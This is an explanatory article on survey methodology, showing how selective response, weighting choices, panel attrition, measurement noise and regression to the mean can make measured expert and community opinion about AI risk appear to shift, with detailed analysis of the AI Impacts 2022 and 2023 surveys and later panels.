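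A more conventional panel gave similar results. The research organisation RAND paid 3,666 people two dollars per interview to answer every week, and about 80% did, so selective response could have little effect. Obama's share of the two-party vote fell no lower than 51% in the RAND panel and 50% in the Xbox poll. But in Pew's polls, which had response rates below 10%, it fell from 55% to 48%.

People who are more willing to take a survey may also be more willing to vote. If so, Pew's October figures might have been a fair guide to how an election held then would have gone, even though few people had changed sides. Gelman and colleagues raise this possibility but call it speculative, noting that the shortage of Democratic respondents was brief and that the party make-up of the electorate hardly varies between elections.

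### Why weighting by age, sex or education falls short

Pollsters weight by age, sex and education because the census gives them the correct totals. This works if, for example, young people rarely reply and hold different views from older people. It fails when willingness to reply depends on the opinion itself. Suppose that 40% of men and 40% of women are concerned about AI, and that concerned people of either sex are 1.5 times as likely to reply. The sample contains men and women in the right proportions, but half of each appear concerned, so weighting by sex leaves the estimate at 50%.

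Weighting on a variable may remove little of the bias, even when the variable is clearly linked to the opinion. Suppose 20% of a field has published on AI safety, and 80% of those researchers are concerned, compared with 30% of the rest, so that 40% of the field is concerned overall. With *k* at 1.5, the raw survey result is 50%, and weighting safety researchers back to 20% of the sample lowers it only to 48.4%, because concerned people within each group are still more likely to reply.

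The best variable to weight on is usually an earlier answer to the same question. Suppose the team knows that 40% of the field were concerned a year ago, and that 95% of those people and one in thirty of the others are concerned now. Weighting on the earlier answer lowers the estimate from 50% to 41.6%, which removes most of the error. Party and past vote worked well in 2012 because they predict a person's vote almost this reliably.

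The Xbox users had named their party before the debate, so the debate couldn't have affected that answer. Weighting by current party instead would hide a real swing if people changed party whenever they changed their vote. The same would happen in a survey of AI risk if an analyst weighted every wave to contain the same share of people who "feel part of the AI safety community". Someone who becomes worried about AI may start to feel part of that community, and the weights would then cancel out the change of mind. This was a minor problem in 2012, when Gelman and colleagues weighted first-time interviews by the party people named on the day and got results close to those from the panel.

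The target make-up can be approximate when the goal is to estimate a trend. The estimated swings in 2012 barely depended on the party make-up the researchers assumed, because the swings were similar in each party.

Teams surveying AI researchers could use facts from before the first wave, such as a person's publications, employer or signature on a public statement about AI risk. Some of these are on public record for everyone invited, including those who never reply, so the team can check directly whether signatories have become more likely to answer. Where no record exists, the team can ask respondents whether they signed a particular statement, much as Pew asked about 2008. Asking people how worried they were three years ago is less reliable, because they may adjust their memories to fit their current views.

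### What could change who answers

In *Mark Palko, Doug Rivers, and Nate Silver scooped us!* (2022), Gelman credits the blogger Mark Palko with describing the cause of the phantom swings in 2012. Palko argued that a candidate's strongest supporters were the most likely to respond. He also described a feedback loop in which supporters of a candidate who was rising in the polls felt happier and responded more, while the other side's supporters felt less happy and responded less.

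News about AI could set off a similar loop. After months of alarming headlines, concerned people may feel that their view is becoming more common and answer readily, while sceptics grow tired of the subject. But the same headlines might prompt sceptics to answer so they can correct what they see as hype. People who have just signed an open letter may also be eager to repeat their view, or may feel they have already given it.

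Payment should usually bring *k* closer to 1, because it gives people without strong views a reason to reply. If concerned people were over-represented before, measured concern may fall between waves just because the team started paying respondents. Survey fatigue might also lower *k*, since people who work on AI safety probably receive more invitations to surveys about AI risk than anyone else. If sceptics boycott a survey because they think its questions assume AI is dangerous, *k* rises, and it falls again if they come back.

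A recognisable sponsor can attract people who share its views and put off those who don't. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports a poll of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. The person who ran it warned that people's views might have affected whether they responded. The estimates were higher than some readers expected from earlier surveys of similar people. One suggested reason was that respondents knew the survey's author thought the risk was high. If so, the sponsor may have influenced the answers as well as who replied.

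### Surveys of self-selected communities

These problems are most severe in surveys of communities that people choose to join. The sample depends on whom an event organiser invites or who finds an open form on a website, and the community itself can change greatly from one year to the next.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed attendees. The 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers made public gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and a mean of 34%. The question didn't specify AI as the cause. These figures depend on who was invited, who answered and who agreed to share their answers.

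Who gets invited probably matters most. One critic objected that the guests were heavily selected for agreement with a particular cluster of ideas. Another listed five other schools of thought about AI risk, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, and an attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented. If a later organiser invited a broader range of people, the average could easily shift. For example, if the same 59 people gave the same answers again and six newcomers each answered 90%, the mean would rise from 34% to 39%.

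A summit of the same name took place in 2023, but the 2026 results contain no figures from an earlier round. The published answers are anonymous, so outsiders couldn't match them to a later round. Older surveys of AI safety specialists are poor starting points for a trend because each had its own invitation list and questions. These surveys include the 2021 poll of 117 people and *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which had 75 responses and a response rate of 56%. The poll of 117 people asked about existential risk from too little technical safety research and from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended.

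Even within one of these lists, the missing answers leave a wide range of possible results. If 22 of the 44 people who replied in 2021 had given answers above some threshold, the number above it among all 117 people on the list could have been from 22 to 95, or 19% to 81%. The range for a shift between two such surveys would be even wider.

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, by contrast lets anyone answer. Its survey of forecasts for 2025 had 421 respondents after filtering. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted it through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. They add that some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in those researchers' followers. According to the research group Epoch AI, three-quarters of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from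 human-level AI above 10%, and half expected such AI by 2030. Most of those with experience in the field had five years or less.

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and in December OpenAI announced o3, a new model with surprisingly strong results. Forecasts made after the announcement were generally more bullish about AI progress. On the final leaderboard, 138 people had made their forecasts before o3 and 275 afterwards, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These were different people, and the excitement over o3 may have attracted a more bullish crowd.

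The organisers had also updated the reference scores shown in the survey. Early respondents read that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 2%, while later ones read that it was 24%. The news must explain much of the shift on that question, because o3 had already beaten the median forecast that earlier respondents gave for the end of 2025. No such score exists for the risk of catastrophe, so a similar shift in stated risk would be much harder to interpret.

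AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, and anyone could take part until 25 January. Participants choose whether to publish their names with their forecasts. A reader could track the people who gave their names in both years, but that group would be unrepresentative, because someone who did well in 2025 has more reason to return and be identified.

The census of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, has run on and off since 2009. *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* invites people who read the site without posting and readers of related blogs. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* also encourages responses from people who hesitate to call themselves rationalists, a label many on the forum use. The number of respondents was 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023. In 2023 the organiser advertised the census in different places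 over several weeks to see which brought in the most people, and about one respondent in six came from the chat service Discord.

The census question labelled "Global Catastrophic Risk" asks for the probability that humanity will reach 2100 *without* a catastrophe, which, as one respondent pointed out, is the opposite of what the label suggests. The median answer fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023, so the implied risk rose from 30% to 35%, though the label makes it look like a small fall. The question also covers catastrophes from any cause, which makes it a poor measure of views on AI.

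Even that rise is weak evidence of a shift. The mean answer moved by only 1.6 points, from 59.2% to 57.6%, and two random samples of these sizes would often differ by more than that through chance alone. All the questions are optional, and about one respondent in eight skipped this one in each year, which gives opinion a second chance to affect who answers. (In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, at least 95% of respondents answered each type of question that mentioned extinction, so selection there must happen mainly before people start the survey.)

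In the 2023 census, 349 of the 540 people who answered a question about earlier participation had never taken it before, so none of them can have changed a census answer since 2022. Another 166 had taken it before, but not necessarily in 2022. The public data have no identifier linking a person's answers across years. An analyst could still compare first-timers with returning respondents within a single year to see whether newcomers raised or lowered the average.

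Age provides another check on turnover. If the same people answer every year, their mean age rises by a year each time. According to *2022 Survey Results*, the mean age in the LessWrong surveys was 27 from 2009 to 2014, 28 in 2016 and 30 in 2022. It rose by only about three years in thirteen, so younger respondents must have been replacing older ones. This turnover could also explain a change in the community's average view over the same period.

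The effective altruism survey covers a neighbouring community, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. By one reader's count, about 40% fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022. The reader warned that the survey's percentages could give a false impression of growth. Although the share of respondents on the centre-left had risen, their number had fallen by about 300.

Measured concern about AI could rise in the same way. Suppose 300 of 1,000 respondents consider AI the most important problem in the first wave. All 300 answer the second wave, but 400 of the other 700 don't. The share who put AI first rises from 30% to 50%, even if nobody has changed their mind.

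Self-selection matters less when researchers can match each person's answers across surveys. The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched 89 attendees' forms from before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from the 40–60% range to 70%. A different mix of respondents can't explain the rise, because the same people answered both times. Some may have given the answer they thought the speakers wanted, and a second form on the same day can't show whether the change lasted.

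## Surveys of AI researchers that draw a new sample each time

The AI Impacts surveys go only to researchers on an invitation list, so outsiders can check much of what changed between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when respondents' estimates of AI risk appeared to fall.

The fall comes from a question in which respondents assume human-level AI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Between the two waves, the mean for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", fell from 14% to 9%, the median stayed at 5%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in the first wave and 2,704 in the second, the fall in that share is between 5 and 15 points after allowing for the margin of error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

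The same question appeared in 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the means for the first two waves, and the group's page on the 2023 survey gives the mean for the third.

| Mean probability of each outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
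| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9% in both 2016 and 2023 but higher in 2022, so something unusual about the 2022 sample could explain both the rise and the fall. The longer trend also depends on which outcomes are included. The two bad outcomes together add up to 23% in 2016, 31% in 2022 and 27% in 2023, which makes researchers look more pessimistic in 2023 than in 2016.

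### What differed between the two samples

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
| Authors invited | A random half of those who published in 2021 | All who published in 2022 and whose address the team could find |
| People contacted | About 4,271 | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) |
| Survey open | 12 June to 3 August | 11 to 24 October |
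| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Finished the survey | 73% | 95% |
| Answered the question on outcomes | 559 | 2,704 |

Some of these differences are harmless. The team invited only half the authors in 2022 because it shared the list with another survey, but a random half differs from the whole only by chance. The response rate hardly changed, although different kinds of people may have replied.

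The difference in completion is more worrying. In 2023, 97% of respondents answered the question on outcomes, apparently because they couldn't skip it. In 2022, only 76% answered it. The number who answered (559) is close to the number who finished the survey (536), which suggests that everyone's survey included the question and that most of the other 179 respondents quit before reaching it.

Those 179 people could account for part of the fall. If none of them would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more, the share for the whole 2022 sample would have been 36%, slightly below the 2023 figure. That assumption is extreme, but even if 30% of them would have done so, the 2022 share would have been 44%, and the fall would have been six points instead of ten.

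Payment may be one reason more people finished in 2023. AI Impacts began that wave with a trial in which it offered $50 each to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. Those offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. AI Impacts' write-up of the 2022 wave mentions no payment, though the team's *FAQ* says it has experimented over the years with how much to pay.

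If the 2022 respondents received less or nothing, the money could have lowered measured concern in 2023 by bringing in people with weaker views. An analyst could test this by comparing the answers that the trial's paid and unpaid groups gave before the team extended the offer, since the groups differed only by chance when the invitations went out. With perhaps 150 respondents in each group, however, the analyst could distinguish only a gap of about 11 points or more from chance.

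### What the comparison of venues rules out

The survey added four of its six venues in 2023, and researchers who publish there might worry less than those who publish at the original two, the large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not, and concluded that the two groups held similar opinions.

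The figures they published to support this are all about timing. The two groups' dates for human-level AI differed by about three months. For most narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the gap was less than half a year. The largest gap was 6.3 years, for the date when machines could do every occupation, but the average answer to that question had moved by 48 years since 2022. The new venues therefore can't explain why researchers' forecasts moved earlier.

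But the comparison has no row for the question about extremely bad outcomes. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that opinions were very similar "where we checked", but the journal version omits that qualification. It also puts the original venues' share of 2023 participants at 58%. That figure is 1,895 of 3,270 people, including 492 who opened the survey but answered nothing.

Even so, the new venues are unlikely to explain the whole fall in stated risk. Suppose authors from the original venues supplied 58% of the answers and hadn't changed their views, so that 48% of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. For the total to fall to 38%, only about 24% of the other respondents could have given that answer. A gap that wide would be obvious in a sample of 2,704, and the team could hardly have described the two groups as having very similar opinions. A ten-point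 gap would be easier to miss, and would account for about four points of the fall.

The check also can't rule out other changes in who responded, because it compares 2023 respondents only with each other. The NeurIPS and ICML authors who answered in 2023 may have differed from those who answered in 2022, since the two groups had published a year apart and each had its own reasons for replying or not.

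Reweighting the 2023 sample to match the 2022 one probably wouldn't show whether minds or respondents had changed either, because the characteristics Grace and colleagues recorded are poor predictors of people's answers. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both universities and industry, and 5% whether respondents had studied in Asia, North America or elsewhere.

In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field. But a change in seniority alone would lower the overall figure by ten points only if everyone in the new sample had that much experience. If a change in who responded caused the fall between waves, it was mostly a change in something the surveys didn't record, such as how worried people already were when they received the invitation.

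### How much selective response the fall would need

The share of respondents who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance could fall from 48% to 38% without anyone changing their views. By the response-rate formula, this would happen if the response rate of these concerned researchers fell by about a third relative to everyone else's. For example, the true share might have been 38% in both years, with concerned researchers 1.5 times as likely as others to reply in 2022 and equally likely in 2023. To match the overall response rates, 21% of concerned researchers and 14% of the others would have replied in 2022, and 15% of each group in 2023.

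Two groups' response rates could plausibly differ by seven points. The difference could also have changed between the surveys, for reasons such as payment, wider publicity and a shorter time to answer. The 2022 survey stayed open for more than seven weeks, while most people invited in 2023 had nine days.

The fall in the mean is harder to explain this way. If only the mix of concerned and unconcerned respondents changed, and each group's average answer stayed the same, moving 10% of the sample from the concerned group to the unconcerned group would lower the mean by a tenth of the gap between the two averages. A five-point fall would therefore need a gap of 50 points. But if 48% of respondents in 2022 had averaged 50 points more than the rest, the mean that year would have been at least 24%, instead of 14%.

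This kind of shift could lower the mean by at most about three points. The rest of the fall must have happened within the two groups, for instance because very high answers became rarer. Selective response could still be responsible if willingness to reply fell most among the most worried, so that people who would have answered 50% stayed away more than those who would have answered 10%.

### A fall confined to one question

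A change in who responds should affect the answers to every question about the same worry. The surveys also asked directly about human extinction, giving several versions of the question to different random groups. Two versions appeared in both waves.

| | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, both waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming human-level AI | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% |
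| Inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% |

The answers to the extinction questions barely changed. The 2022 figures come from only 149 and 162 people, so each comparison is imprecise. Pooling the two comparisons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about three points either way. This is consistent with a small fall but not with one of five points.

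That counts against most of the explanations considered so far. If worried researchers had become much less willing to reply, or if unworried ones had quit the 2022 survey early, answers to the extinction questions should have fallen too, because the people who gave them had also answered the question about outcomes. It also counts against a general change of mind, since researchers who had become less worried about AI should have lowered their answers to both.

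Answers to other questions about AI risk show no general decline in concern either. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 68% to 70%. The surveys also presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The share who thought this pointed to a very important problem, or to one of the most important in the field, fell from 58% to 54%, but the share who thought the problem more valuable to work on than others in AI rose from 27% to 31%. The share who attributed other people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research fell from 59% to 55%.

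Something specific to the question about outcomes may therefore have caused much of the fall. AI Impacts lists changes in question order and flow among the differences between the two waves. Earlier questions can affect how people divide 100% among five loosely defined outcomes, perhaps more than they affect a single estimate of the chance of extinction.

A real change in beliefs could also produce the pattern. Respondents must assume that human-level AI will exist when they answer the question about outcomes, but not when they answer the extinction questions. If researchers had come to see human-level AI as more likely to arrive but less dangerous once it did, their answers to the outcomes question would fall and their answers to the extinction questions might stay the same. It would be unwise to rely on this explanation, because the 2023 averages are not very consistent with each other.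 Respondents gave a mean probability of 9% to outcomes as bad as extinction if human-level AI exists, but 16% to extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances of any kind.

The evidence is stronger for the shift towards earlier dates for human-level AI. The shift is large, it appears under both answer formats, and the comparison of venues covers it directly. Region is one recorded characteristic that does predict these forecasts, since researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than the rest. But even if the first sample had included none of these researchers and the second had included no one else, the date would have moved by only about 11 years, and it moved by 13. The field's expectations probably did change between 2022 and 2023, either because researchers changed their minds or because people joined and left the field.

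### The dispute over who answers

Critics have mostly disputed the level of risk reported in the surveys. They suspect that people who worry about AI are more eager to take part, and that the 5% median exaggerates what most researchers believe. Katja Grace, who has led every wave, responds in the AI Impacts *FAQ*.

Grace argues first that most people don't know the survey asks about risk when they decide whether to take it. The invitation describes the subject as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk. People who open the survey can see only three pages before they have to answer something, and only the third mentions extinction. About 15% of the people who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any, and many of them probably left before that page. Of those who answered something, 95% reached the end. Grace reasons that if questions about extinction put sceptics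 off, more of them would have left when they reached one.

Grace also doubts that the sponsors' names attract many worried people. In 2022, the team tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its concern about AI risk. Response rates before reminders were 8–9% whichever logos appeared. Grace acknowledges that this wasn't a careful experiment, because the team was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. The team also didn't compare the answers given by people who saw different logos.

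Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably over-represented. They tend to know about the survey, and a few wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer Grace would expect from nearly everyone in the safety community.

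A rough calculation supports the view that this group is too small to change the result much. Suppose 80% of these highly interested people gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and they were three times as likely as others to respond. Correcting for this would lower the overall share from 38% to about 35%.

The critics have a case. The invitation was vague, but it named some of the researchers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, which had received a lot of press coverage. Some people also decline because of their opinions. In 2024, the team gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it, and two said they feared the effects of such research, including support for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate how common such refusals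 are.

The median is also sensitive to who replies. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. If people with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be 50%, and with any stronger bias the true median would be below 5%. At the threefold ratio considered earlier, the true share would be only 31%.

Grace's most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have discussed a subject a few times at most are unlikely to take a survey to promote a view on it, so it is hard to argue that committed worriers produce the 5% median. A milder bias could remain, because even among people who have hardly considered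 the matter, those who find AI unsettling may be more willing to spend fifteen minutes answering questions about its future.

The team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 wave. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction (10%, against 5% in Europe and North America), so a fully representative sample might have shown slightly more concern. But like weighting by sex or region, this comparison can't show whether more worried people were more likely to reply than otherwise similar people.

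Grace makes a good case that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, even if the exact median is uncertain. But that case doesn't extend to the trend, whose reliability depends on whether any bias was the same in both years. Most of the evidence comes from 2023. The argument from low dropout is much weaker for 2022, when about a quarter of respondents didn't finish, and the team looked up non-respondents only in 2023. Grace also defends the median, which didn't change between the waves. The mean and the share of respondents above 10% did change, and both are more sensitive to how many very worried people respond.

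### Newer surveys and the missing link between waves

More recent surveys of AI researchers can't extend the series. O'Donovan and colleagues published one in 2025 with about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but its response rate was 4%. AI Impacts, which has a stake in the comparison, adds that O'Donovan and colleagues chose the population by a process that wasn't transparent, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and don't appear to have reported any attempt to measure nonresponse bias.

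A 4% response rate doesn't prove that those results are less accurate. The AI Impacts survey got no response from 85% of the people it contacted, and large surveys often have response rates no higher than that. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but based on that analysis they expected about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. The lower rate still makes the two surveys poorly suited to measuring change, because different researchers drew up the lists and different people may have chosen to reply.

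In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Treating the difference as a rise in support for slowing AI would be a similar mistake, because the first question was about what researchers want to happen and the second was about which pace would make them most hopeful. A person could consistently give different answers to the two.

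AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer results in the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that they should be out soon. They don't appear to have come out as of early December 2026. If the mean for extremely bad outcomes stayed near 9% in this third annual wave, the 14% in 2022 would look more like a peculiarity of that year's survey than the start of a decline.

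AI Impacts has also tried to find out whether individuals changed their minds, though over an earlier period. In 2022, it contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a related one from 2019 and asked them the same questions again, a design it called a "matched panel". Its write-up of the 2022 wave describes the design but gives no results, and the panel ends too early to explain what happened between 2022 and 2023.

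Some people must have answered in both 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues note that many researchers have now taken the survey before. The 738 respondents from 2022 could make up at most 27% of the 2023 sample, and the actual share is probably far lower, since a person had to publish at one of the venues again, receive another invitation and accept it. The public data are anonymous, so outsiders can't identify these people. The team sent each invitation to a named researcher's email address, and if it kept a record linking addresses to answers, it could privately compare each person's answers across the two years and publish only the averages.

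Even a small overlap between the samples would be informative. If half of the 2022 respondents were eligible again in 2023 and 30% of those replied, about 110 people would have answered in both years, or 4% of the 2023 sample. If their individual answers typically moved by 20 points up or down, the average change would have a margin of error of about four points, just small enough to distinguish a five-point fall from no change.

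## Panels and other records that re-ask the same people

The earliest panel of AI researchers shows that asking the same people again can give a very different result from comparing two samples. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 researchers who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Eighty-four replied, and 49 of them gave usable answers that the team could match to their old ones. The team also surveyed a new sample of conference authors.

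| Date by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in 2016, new sample in 2019 | 2058 | 2060 |
| The 49 people who answered both times | 2062 | 2076 |

The two samples suggest that expectations hardly moved in three years, while the panel suggests that individuals pushed their predicted date back by 14 years. Both results are uncertain. With only 49 people, the panel's shift wasn't statistically significant. The new sample answered a question about an easier target, machines that beat the typical paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the panel answered the original question about every task. An easier target should bring an earlier predicted date, so the change in definition may have hidden a similar delay in the new sample.

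For narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, respondents in 2016 estimated when AI could feasibly do it, while those in 2019 estimated when someone would do it and make it public. That change can only push dates later, but the new sample gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones. Zhang and colleagues reason that an earlier date in such a case shows for certain that researchers' beliefs have changed. The wording can't explain the earlier dates, but the new sample contained different people, so the results don't show that any individual changed their mind.

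### Attrition

Panels lose members between waves. This attrition can leave a group that no longer resembles the original one, but it can't change the answers of those who remain.

The usual test for whether dropout has skewed a panel is to compare the first-wave answers of people who stayed with those of people who left. In 2016, the 49 people who went on to answer again gave a date for human-level AI four years later than the full sample did. Of the 2016 respondents who didn't reply in 2019, 29% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who did reply, and researchers with that background tend to expect human-level AI sooner. The panel therefore leaned slightly from the start towards people who gave later dates.

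The test can only detect differences that existed before people left. Suppose 100 panel members put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average. Thirty of them raise their estimates to 30%, leave research for policy jobs and ignore the second survey. The 70 who stay go from 10% to 12%. Both groups averaged 10% in the first wave, so the test finds no difference between them. The measured rise is two percentage points, although the average among all 100 has risen by 7.4.

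A team can guard against bias from dropouts by asking them one short question, perhaps for a higher payment. Otherwise, it can report the lowest and highest possible counts. If 14 of the 70 people who stayed raised their estimates, then between 14 and 44 of the original 100 did, depending on how many of the 30 dropouts also raised theirs.

### Panel conditioning

Answering one survey can change how people answer the next, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone asked to estimate the risk of extinction may start reading about it and become more or less worried. That change of mind would be real, but people outside the panel wouldn't have shared it. Panel members may also learn to give answers that lead to fewer follow-up questions, or repeat their earlier figure to seem consistent.

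To test for conditioning, a team can ask newly recruited people the same question during the panel's second wave. If the panel's answers have changed and the newcomers answer as the panel first did, being in the panel may have caused the change. But the newcomers may also differ because the panel has lost members. Comparing the 2019 panel with that year's new sample has this problem, and the two groups also answered different questions.

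A cleaner test is to split the panel at random when it starts, ask one half about catastrophe in both waves, and ask the other half only in the second. The two halves otherwise have the same experience of the panel, so a gap between their second-wave answers shows the effect of having answered the question before. This wouldn't detect the effect of simply being in the panel, since both halves have spent the same time thinking about AI.

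### Noise that looks like movement

Suppose 90 panel members all think the risk is roughly 10% and never change their minds. They have no exact figure in mind, so in each wave a random third write 5%, another third write 10% and the rest write 20%. Between any two waves, about 30 people will raise their answer, 30 will lower it and 30 will repeat it. Two-thirds of the panel will seem to have changed their minds, although the average is 11.7% in every wave.

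A third wave exposes the noise. The table follows the same three groups, sorted by what they did between the first two waves.

| Average answer | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who rose | 6.7% | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| 30 who stayed the same | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 30 who fell | 16.7% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

Among people whose answers rose between the first and second waves, third answers fell to 11.7%, the same as everyone else's. If these people had changed their minds for good, their answers would have stayed near 16.7%. Comparing the third wave with the first would wrongly suggest that half of the rise had lasted, because selecting people whose answers rose also selects people whose first answer happened to be low.

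In a real panel, people's settled views differ, so the groups won't all end up at the same figure. Analysts can instead check whether the first or second answer better predicts the third. The two will predict it equally well if nobody's belief has changed, but the second will do better if people revised their beliefs and kept the new ones.

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey studied answers to 183 questions from General Social Survey respondents who gave three interviews between 2006 and 2014. Most of the change they observed was short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues. AI may now be such an issue, but it would take panel data to show that people's views of it had changed for good.

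The same idea gives an estimate of how much real change there was. Call a person's change between the first two waves *D*₁ and their change between the next two *D*₂. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. Covariance is negative when people who rose in one period tend to fall in the next. If noise is equally large in each wave and unrelated between waves, and changes of belief in one period don't predict those in the next, then

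variance of real changes = variance of *D*₁ + 2 × covariance of *D*₁ and *D*₂.

In the example, the variance of *D*₁ is 77.8 and the covariance is −38.9, so the variance of real changes is zero.

The assumptions can fail in both directions. Someone who remembers an arbitrary 5% and writes it again will appear to hold a firm view. If a news story alarms someone and they calm down within a year, their answers will look like noise, even though they sincerely changed their mind twice.

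### Regression to the mean

Noise is especially misleading when analysts pick out people with extreme answers. In the example, the 30 people who answered 20% in the first wave average 11.7% in the second, and so do the 30 who answered 5%. This pattern is called regression to the mean. If AI companies had published a reassuring safety report between the waves, an analyst might wrongly conclude that it had calmed the most worried people.

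The size of regression to the mean depends on how closely people's answers in the two waves agree. If both waves have the same average, *m*, and the same spread of answers, and the correlation between waves is *r*, then people who first answered *x* will on average answer *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*) the second time. With an average of 10% and a correlation of 0.6, people who started at 50% would fall to about 34% with no outside influence.

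One check is to run the comparison backwards, grouping people by their second-wave answers. Those who answered 20% in the second wave had averaged 11.7% in the first, which would suggest that worried people were becoming more worried. Real convergence would also narrow the spread of answers across the whole panel, while regression to the mean leaves it unchanged. To follow extreme groups, a team can select them by their answers in one wave and measure the change between two later waves.

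The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 forecasters and specialists because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If the organisers of such a project choose participants for their extreme answers and use those same answers as the starting point, the two sides will appear to converge even if no argument persuades anyone. A new forecast taken after recruitment but before the debate avoids most of this problem.

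### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest continuing panel of AI experts. It began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves. They are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

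In Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave for the first time. The question was how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Agriculture is an example of Level 9, and the rise of humans is Level 10. Panel members assigned a probability to each level, and the institute used these probabilities to calculate each person's expected level.

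The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares people who answered both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Mean expected level | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

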